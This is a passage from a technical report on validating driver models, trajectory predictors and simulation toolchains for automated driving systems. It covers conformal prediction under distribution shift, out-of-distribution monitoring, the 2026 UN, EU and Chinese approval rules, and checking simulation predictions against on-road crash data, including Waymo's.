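provided that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it falls within the circle.

The guarantee is an average over new cases and over the held-out samples that the developer might have drawn. For a particular sample of 99 cases, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and for a sample of 999 it is typically within about 1 point. A 99.9% region requires at least 999 held-out cases. A region can also reach 90% coverage on average and still fail often in cut-ins.

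If a vehicle makes ten forecasts a second and its prediction regions have 90% coverage, on average one outcome per second will fall outside its region. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, avoid this by setting the regions from only the largest error in each recorded drive. The regions then cover the whole of a new drive with the stated probability, but they are larger.

### New cities and drivers who react

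The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the held-out ones. If the position errors are normally distributed along both axes and are 50% larger in a new city, the 2.4-metre circle contains the car only 64% of the time.

The effect of moving to a new city depends on the predictor. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a predictor that assumes constant velocity. Its 90th-percentile error barely changed from Boston (23.9 metres) to Singapore (23.7 metres). The coverage guarantee therefore still holds after the move, but it is of little use to a planner because a circle of that radius covers the full width of most roads.

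Learned predictors can be more accurate, but they can also lose more accuracy. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, trained a predictor in one of the two cities and tested it in both. It ranks 415 possible paths, and a rank closer to 1 for the path the vehicle actually took means a better prediction.

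| Test city | Training city | Average error of the top guess | Average rank of the real path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.28 m | 12.5 |
| Singapore | Boston | 4.48 m | 16.6 |
| Boston | Boston | 4.27 m | 12.2 |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.97 m | 17.6 |

The change of city raised the position error by 5% and 16%, but worsened the rank of the real path by 33% and 43%, so it degraded the probabilities more than the leading path. Manas and colleagues report a calibration error of only 0.02 for the full dataset, which mixes the two cities, but none for the unfamiliar city alone, where a validator would most need it.

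The ADS can also cause the change. Developers calibrate the regions with one version of the planner, then give the planner those regions to avoid. The vehicle now drives differently, other drivers respond differently, and the prediction errors used for calibration no longer represent the new ones. Binny and Dixit tested this with three simulated vehicles, each avoiding the regions it predicted for the others. At most 10% of positions should have fallen outside the regions, but 40.4% did.

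### What adaptive versions restore

**Weighting** gives more influence to held-out cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) defines each case's weight as its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. If cut-ins make up 5% of the held-out cases but 20% of traffic in the new city, each cut-in gets a weight of four. This restores average coverage if only the mix of situations has changed. It doesn't correct for drivers in the new city behaving differently in the same situation. If conditions change gradually, developers can give recent cases more weight.

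**Robust versions** enlarge the prediction region in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses the quantile 1 − ε + δ, where 1 − ε is the target coverage and δ is the most that any event's probability can differ between the old and new conditions. With a 90% target and a δ of 5%, the developer takes the 95% quantile. If δ reaches 10%, no finite region is large enough. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also guarantees coverage only up to a stated amount of change, which the developer has to justify before driving in the new conditions.

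**Online adjustment** changes the allowed miss rate as outcomes arrive:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η(ε − m_t),

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and η = 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which enlarges the region, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The rate settles only when about one outcome in ten is a miss, so the long-run average returns to 90% even if drivers' behaviour has changed. But the region grows only after misses, so it gives no protection against the first unusually close cut-in.

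**Repeated recalibration** deals with drivers who react to the vehicle. In each round, Binny and Dixit collected 250 new drives, recalculated the regions and moved the planner's margins part of the way towards them. After four rounds, 11.0% of positions fell outside the regions in the three-vehicle test, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each round. The process is certain to settle only if each round changes behaviour less than the one before. Without retraining, the regions began to change again in later rounds. Computers also controlled the other vehicles, so the experiment does not show how human drivers would adapt.

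### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

An ADS could instead detect that its predictions have become unreliable and slow down or hand over control. Disagreement within an ensemble is one possible signal, but *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) found that it worked poorly on the Shifts dataset, whose test scenes include cities and weather missing from the training data. The paper measured the probability that an unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a familiar one, which is 50% for random guessing. Ensembles of five networks reached 51% and 52%, and the best earlier method reached 57%.

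De Vita and colleagues' own method reached 71%, meaning it still ranked almost three in ten pairs of scenes wrongly. It scores a scene by hiding the second half of each road user's observed movement, predicting it from the first half, and calculating how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to correct the error. This takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and doesn't require waiting to see what road users do next. On another dataset, Argoverse, unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced lower scores than familiar ones, so an alarm set for high scores could miss them.

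The prediction errors themselves are another possible signal. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, compare blocks of 50 successive errors with the pattern in familiar traffic and add up the differences:

W_k = max(0, W_(k−1) + D_k − ζ).

D_k is the difference for block k, and ζ is an allowance for normal variation. W stays near zero under ordinary fluctuations, but a lasting change makes it grow until it triggers an alarm. Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by an average of half a metre to create unfamiliar scenes. This raised the average prediction error by 148%, from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

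An alarm sensitive enough to catch 95% of the altered scenes also went off in 24% of familiar scenes on US highways, 31% in Boston and Singapore, and 39% in Beijing. If one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, only about 4% of alarms would be correct even on the highways. That may be acceptable if the vehicle responds by leaving a slightly longer gap, but not if it responds by stopping. The monitor can also measure prediction errors only after other drivers have moved, so it works better for snow or a new city than for a single sudden cut-in.

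### Too little caution and too much

Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test shows the consequences of error in both directions. The ego vehicle had to cross the other's path and reach its goal within 30 seconds. The test allowed the prediction regions to miss 15% of positions.

| Safety margin | Collisions in 200 runs | Failed to arrive, without a collision | Positions outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
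| None | 86 | 0 | – |
| Calibrated once | 0 | 19 | 0.3% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 1 | 6 | 12.4% |
| Recalibrated, with retraining | 3 | 3 | 4.1% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large here, but too small in the three-vehicle test. The ego vehicle avoided every collision but sometimes stalled because its plan left it no way through. Recalibrating repeatedly fixed most of the stalls, which Binny and Dixit count as a higher success rate, but their measure treats a collision and a late arrival as equally bad. A developer who considers a collision 1,000 times as bad as a late arrival would prefer the overcautious version on these figures, although differences of one to three collisions could be due to chance.

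On a real road, a vehicle that stalls in a junction blocks other traffic. The validator should therefore ask for the numbers of collisions, hard-braking events and stalled runs from the same test, because a developer can improve any one of them by making the others worse.

### When the simulator shares the predictor's errors

Closed-loop tests are misleading if the simulated road users come from the same model that the ADS uses to predict them. In the earlier example, real drivers cut in 10% of the time, but the predictor gives a probability of 2%. If its model also controls the simulated cars, they cut in 2% of the time and the forecast looks perfectly calibrated. The vehicle holds its speed and has 0.6 collisions per 1,000 simulated encounters, compared with 3 on the road. Conformal regions calibrated in this simulation would pass their coverage test too. Separate networks trained on the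 same recordings do not solve the problem, because both will miss any behaviour the recordings lack.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving software, its simulator and the system that evaluates the driving all build on one foundation model. A better understanding of human behaviour therefore benefits all three, and a deliberately different simulator might be less realistic. However, sharing a model could also lead Waymo's simulated drivers to behave as its vehicles predict, although it does not prove that they do so exactly. This makes evidence from outside the shared model more important, above all comparisons of the vehicles' forecasts with what real drivers did next.

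Developers can also vary the simulated traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner among replayed vehicles, IDM drivers and drivers controlled by a separate learned model. The learned drivers add behaviour that the other two lack. *nuPlan-R* (2025) finds that such drivers can cut in, change lanes and steer around a conflict in response to the ego vehicle. If an ADS does well only among drivers built from its own model, the validator has reason to suspect that the ADS and those drivers share an error.

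A tester can also change the simulated drivers' behaviour without updating the predictor. In the example, the tester raises the cut-in rate from 2% to 10% but leaves the forecast at 2%. Collisions rise fivefold, which shows how much the safety result depends on the predictor's accuracy.

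## Submitting the evidence for approval and checking it on the road

A developer who has tested an ADS in simulation must still convince an authority that the results are trustworthy. Under the newest rules, the developer chooses much of the method, including how to represent the human driver, but must submit a safety case, a structured argument linking each safety claim to evidence. The developer must also monitor the vehicle in service.

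### The rules as of December 2026

The UN vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is mainly for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a safety case showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor does so under GTR 26.

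Neither Regulation 185 nor GTR 26 applies automatically. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, which started a six-month objection period. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, and it will not bind any party that objects. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for GTR 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Each must now decide how much of it to write into national law. A party that finds it cannot adopt the text only has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

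| Rule | Status | Comparison with a human driver | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR 26 | Established in June 2026; each country decides on adoption | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Required alongside track and road tests; the developer must show that it is credible |
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period ends in late January 2027 | Same as GTR 26 | Same as GTR 26 |
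| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; latest version dated March 2026 | No more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | Authorities assess simulation results against set criteria |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | At least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver | Required during development, alongside track and road tests |

The UN texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a large change from UN Regulation 157, which contains two ready-made driver models.

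*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a comparable manually driven vehicle. This requires a comparison of rates with manual vehicles, including those with tired and distracted drivers, whereas the UN standard requires a comparison with a competent driver. An ADS could have fewer crashes than ordinary drivers and still fail to avoid a collision that a competent driver would have avoided, so evidence prepared for one standard may not satisfy the other. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, a 2026 amendment begins to lift the EU's limit on production numbers, but only for automated valet parking.

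China's standard applies to systems whether or not they need a person ready to take over, but it excludes automated parking. Inspectors check the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file, and a third-party laboratory then runs its own simulations, track tests and road tests, as 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) reported in *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026).

### What a credibility assessment has to show

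A simulation toolchain is the set of models and programs that produce a test result, including the simulated drivers and the models of the vehicle, its sensors and the weather. In a credibility assessment, the developer shows that the toolchain is good enough for the claim it supports. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, the draft GTR required manufacturers to document the toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. A late amendment made explicit the duty to document each toolchain's scope and limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

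A driver model's scope should list the manoeuvres, speeds and gaps for which the model has passed a test. The scope limits what an assessor can check in simulation, because draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) expects virtual confirmatory tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If the model has passed tests only for cut-ins at 12 metres or more, an assessor would need a test track to check a 10-metre cut-in.

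**Limitations and assumptions** are more useful when the developer states the direction of the error they cause. "The model does not represent distraction" is true of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) but leaves the assessor to work out the consequence. A better entry would add that simulated following drivers always brake in time, so the simulation underestimates how often other cars hit the ADS from behind.

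The validation data should be separate from the fitting data and relevant to the claim. Close agreement on average following gaps, for example, does not support a claim about emergency braking. The developer should also explain any discrepancy as well as report its size. Suppose simulated drivers begin braking 0.3 seconds before recorded drivers do. If the cause is a missing perception delay, the developer can expect the same error in other conflicts and correct it, but an unexplained error may be larger elsewhere.

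The statement of uncertainty should list which sources of uncertainty its range includes, because a developer could honestly report either a narrow or a wide range as "the 90% range". In the earlier braking example, the crash probability ranged from 2.2% to 2.8% with sampling error alone and from 0.8% to 5.4% when uncertainty about response times was included.

**Numerical error** comes from the computation itself. If the software updates the simulated driver every 0.1 seconds, braking can start up to 0.1 seconds late. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by up to 1 metre during that delay. The usual check is to halve the time step and repeat the tests. If the number of collisions changes noticeably, the original step was too long.

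The last item is **change control**. The EU regulation provides for an identification number for the ADS software that is relevant to approval. A driver model needs one too, because refitting it can change a safety result even if the vehicle stays the same. If engineers shorten a reference driver's delay from 1.2 to 1.0 seconds, the smallest cut-in gap it can handle at a closing speed of 10 m/s falls from 20.3 to 18.3 metres. An ADS that needs 19 metres would then fail a comparison it had previously passed. The developer therefore has to store each version of the model with its data and settings, and repeat every test that depends on the model when it changes.

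London points out that the draft set no minimum accuracy and instead expected quality in proportion to the risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objects that the credibility rules are too detailed, covering even the qualifications of individual staff, yet give no benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint is more serious for driver models, because an assessor can find every required document in place and still have no rule for deciding whether 80% coverage in cut-ins is enough.

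According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance lets assessors request more evidence and vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges, as long as the toolchain can handle the changes. For a driver model, slightly lengthening or shortening the response delay would often reveal the most. But the rules for assessment are unfinished. According to a British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

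### What the new ISO specification adds

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 provides a common method for qualifying virtual test environments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method assesses how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how the testers use it.

A driver model could pass on one level and fail on another. Suppose its predictions match held-out cut-ins, so its performance is good, but the engineers kept no record of which recordings they used for fitting. Nobody can then confirm that the test data were new, so this gap in the development process undermines the performance result. Or suppose the performance and the development process are both sound, but a different team uses the model to simulate cut-ins at junctions. The fault is then in the use, and accuracy on motorways does not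 make up for it. Separating the levels helps because a team that buys a qualified simulator might otherwise assume that its own results are qualified too.

The specification can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. It qualifies the test environment, so a vehicle can still fail in a simulator that meets the specification. It also does not define a competent and careful driver. Daniel Quirke of the ADS developer Wayve, which contributed to the specification, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests that it does not fully cover them yet. There are also no standard measures of simulation quality yet, but London describes an industry group that is trying to agree on them.

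### Who defines the competent and careful driver

Draft UN guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept rather than a particular model. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, use a behaviour-based approach, or combine several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any one is better. With a behaviour-based approach, a manufacturer might specify that a careful driver slows down outside a school at drop-off time, then check that the ADS does so. Manufacturers that use data on a population of drivers should select, process and interpret those data appropriately.

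The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). The guidance is meant to explain the regulations without adding obligations.

There is a good case for leaving the choice of driver model open. Of the two models in Regulation 157, one brakes too late and the other reacts to cars that pose no threat. Replacing a model in an international regulation takes years. A motorway model is also of no use for a delivery vehicle on a housing estate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that ways of measuring human driving performance are still being researched, so setting a standard too early could create more confusion than clarity.

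The risk is that manufacturers will choose a standard their vehicle already meets. The choice can have a large effect even if every candidate is a real human driver. The next table uses the reaction-time distribution from the section on Regulation 157, again with a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s².

| Reference driver | Reaction time | Smallest cut-in gap without a collision |
|---|---|---|
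| Quicker than 90% of drivers | 0.60 s | 14.3 m |
| Median driver | 0.88 s | 17.1 m |
| Quicker than 10% of drivers | 1.29 s | 21.2 m |

An ADS that needs 16 metres passes when compared with the second and third drivers but fails when compared with the first. A manufacturer can run all three comparisons and submit the most favourable one without breaking any rule about simulation accuracy, because all three models may be fitted accurately.

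Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical human is insufficient without objective criteria, and warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. The Alliance agrees that the human standard has no measurable baseline, but would prefer specific performance measures for each scenario. It disagrees with Consumer Reports mainly about who should do the checking, since manufacturers could check these measures themselves.

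The difficulty predates the UN rules. In their work on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and something safer than the average driver. Their report includes the view that all three were too low, and it has a section headed "Standards must be measurable".

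An assessor can keep most of the benefits of flexibility while limiting the manufacturer's opportunity to select a favourable result. The assessor would require the manufacturer to name its reference driver before the tests, state where that driver falls in the range of human performance, and also report results for at least one published model. The manufacturer could still argue that the published model is wrong for its vehicle, but it could not leave out an unfavourable comparison.

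### A one-page record for each driver model

Safety cases are long, and the information about a driver model may be scattered through reports on data, software and testing. An assessor could ask for a one-page summary. The example below, with invented details, is for a model that controls the cars around an ADS on a motorway.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Simulated road user: follows other cars and cuts in ahead of the ADS |
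| Version | 2.3; response delay refitted in May, all cut-in tests repeated |
| Data | Drone recordings from six German sites; four used for fitting and two for testing |
| Fit | Average gap error of 1.8 metres; largest errors when the car ahead brakes |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | Car-following 92.5% (160 events); cut-ins 80% (40 events) |
| Failures | All eight missed cut-ins ended closer than predicted; no distracted drivers in the model |
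| Domain of use | Dry motorways at 80 to 130 km/h; cut-ins at 12 metres or more; drivers reacting to human-driven cars |
| Effect on the safety claim | Estimate of 0.062 injury crashes per million miles rises to 0.112 if cut-ins below 12 metres are twice as common |

A single page lets an assessor compare the entries. Here the domain of use excludes cut-ins below 12 metres, which cause 80% of the injury crashes in the safety estimate. Most of the estimated risk therefore comes from situations in which the model has never passed a test. Each entry is acceptable on its own, so a reader could easily miss the problem if the entries were in separate reports.

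For a reference driver, the last row would give the number of preventable scenarios that become unpreventable when the response delay changes by, say, 0.2 seconds. For a predictor, it would show how often an error in the probabilities changes what the vehicle does.

### Testing the simulation against the road

Once the vehicle is in service, every mile provides data that nobody could have used to fit the model. To make a proper test of these data, the developer has to commit to predictions first:

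1. Before the service starts, record how often the simulation expects each type of event per million miles, with a range, for a particular version of the ADS.
2. Count the same events on the road, using the same definitions.
3. Compare the two for each type of event separately.
4. Look for the cause of any difference, revise the model, and make new predictions for the next period.

The table continues the earlier risk calculation, with invented counts from the first 2 million miles. The ranges allow only for chance.

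| Event | Predicted | 95% range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at less than 12 metres | 20 | 12 to 29 | 45 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 400 | 361 to 439 | 390 |
| Crash of any kind | 1.6 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Drivers cut in closely more than twice as often as the simulation predicted. If the ADS still crashes in one in 20 of these cut-ins, the estimate rises from 0.062 to about 0.125 injury crashes per million miles. One crash in 2 million miles is compatible with either figure, so the low crash count does not rule out the higher one. Allowing for a 30% error in the predicted frequency would not explain the difference either, because the predicted range would have been roughly 5 to 35 close cut-ins, still below the number observed.

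The developer then has to find out why. The simulated drivers may cut in less readily than real ones, or the ADS may attract cut-ins by leaving more room than human drivers do. Replaying the 45 events helps distinguish these explanations, because it shows whether the simulated drivers would have cut in from the same positions.

Counting early warning signs gives answers sooner than counting crashes, if the signs are related to crashes. The European Commission tested several such signs on the US SHRP2 recordings, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The distance to the car ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In about one in six random pairs of a crash and a normal drive, the normal drive therefore looked more dangerous when judged by time to collision. Such signs are useful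 for finding errors in a simulation but cannot replace crash data.

The comparison also requires a record of exposure. Consumer Reports asks regulators to collect the miles driven with the ADS engaged, since crash counts mean little without them. It also wants reports to show whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether remote staff were assisting it. To test a driver model, the developer also needs the number of cut-ins that ended without incident, which no crash report contains.

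### What Waymo's crash record can and cannot test

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared driverless Waymo vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that the Waymo vehicles' rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower. The Waymo vehicles ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

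The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes differently. Companies must report even minor contact to the federal government, but the human figures come from police records. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all the companies' automated vehicles, including those with a person on board, 22% of crashes definitely or possibly met that standard.

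These judgements could be wrong, but probably not by enough to reverse the result. The true number of reportable Waymo crashes would have to be about three times the number counted for the two rates to be equal. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the human rate leaves out crashes that people should reasonably have reported but did not. Waymo supplied the mileage for its vehicles. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the driverless vehicles they studied and consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow, because someone has to read every description.

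The study is good evidence that these vehicles crash less than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about any driver model used in their development. As with the Michigan simulation, a predicted crash rate can match the real one because an error in how often conflicts arise cancels out an error in how often they end in a crash. The prediction could then fail in a city where drivers cut in at a different rate.

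A breakdown by crash type reveals more. If a developer had simulated the traffic behind the ADS with IDM drivers, who always brake in time, the simulation would have predicted almost no rear-end collisions by other cars. On the road, other vehicles still hit the Waymo cars from behind at 60% of the human rate. The crash record would therefore contradict the driver model, even though it supports the safety of the vehicle.

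Reference drivers are even harder to test in this way. The IIHS comparison is with everyone on the road, including people who were drunk or looking at a phone, so it cannot show whether an attentive person responds after 0.9 or 1.2 seconds, or whether Waymo's ReD model swerves at the right moment. Testing those details requires recordings of people in traffic conflicts.

### Approval as an experiment on public roads

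Checking predictions after approval means some errors will be found only once the vehicle is in public use. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) centres a critique of the EU regulation on this problem. Eriksson argues that the behaviour of an ADS emerges from its interactions with an open environment, so authorities cannot fully inspect or verify it in a laboratory. The regulation therefore limits where the vehicle may drive, provides for scenario tests of its overall behaviour, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, approval never resolves the uncertainty, so authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicle reaches the market, and the public become subjects in an experiment with no clear end.

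The description fits what driver models can deliver. No developer can measure the frequency of the rarest behaviour before release. But waiting until the uncertainty is gone would rule out every ADS, since only large-scale driving can supply the missing data. Human drivers would go on crashing in the meantime, and the IIHS figures suggest that delaying at least one fleet would have done harm. Eriksson's argument therefore supports improving the experiments more strongly than stopping them.

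The choice of what to monitor affects how much harm the public suffers before an error is found. Suppose the simulation predicts 0.8 crashes per million miles, or 8 in 10 million miles, and the developer will investigate if 14 or more occur over that distance. There is about a 3% chance of this happening if the prediction is correct. If the true rate is twice the prediction, the test has a 73% chance of detecting the error, and an average of 16 crashes will have occurred over the 10 million miles. For injury crashes, predicted at 0.062 per million miles, the same test takes about 130 million miles.

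If the cause is that close cut-ins are twice as common as predicted, counting them gives the same chance of detection after 0.8 million miles, during which the vehicles would have about one crash. This works only if the developer predicted the frequency of close cut-ins beforehand and has to act on the result. An authority could require both as a condition of approval and state the count at which the manufacturer must restrict the service until it has explained the difference.
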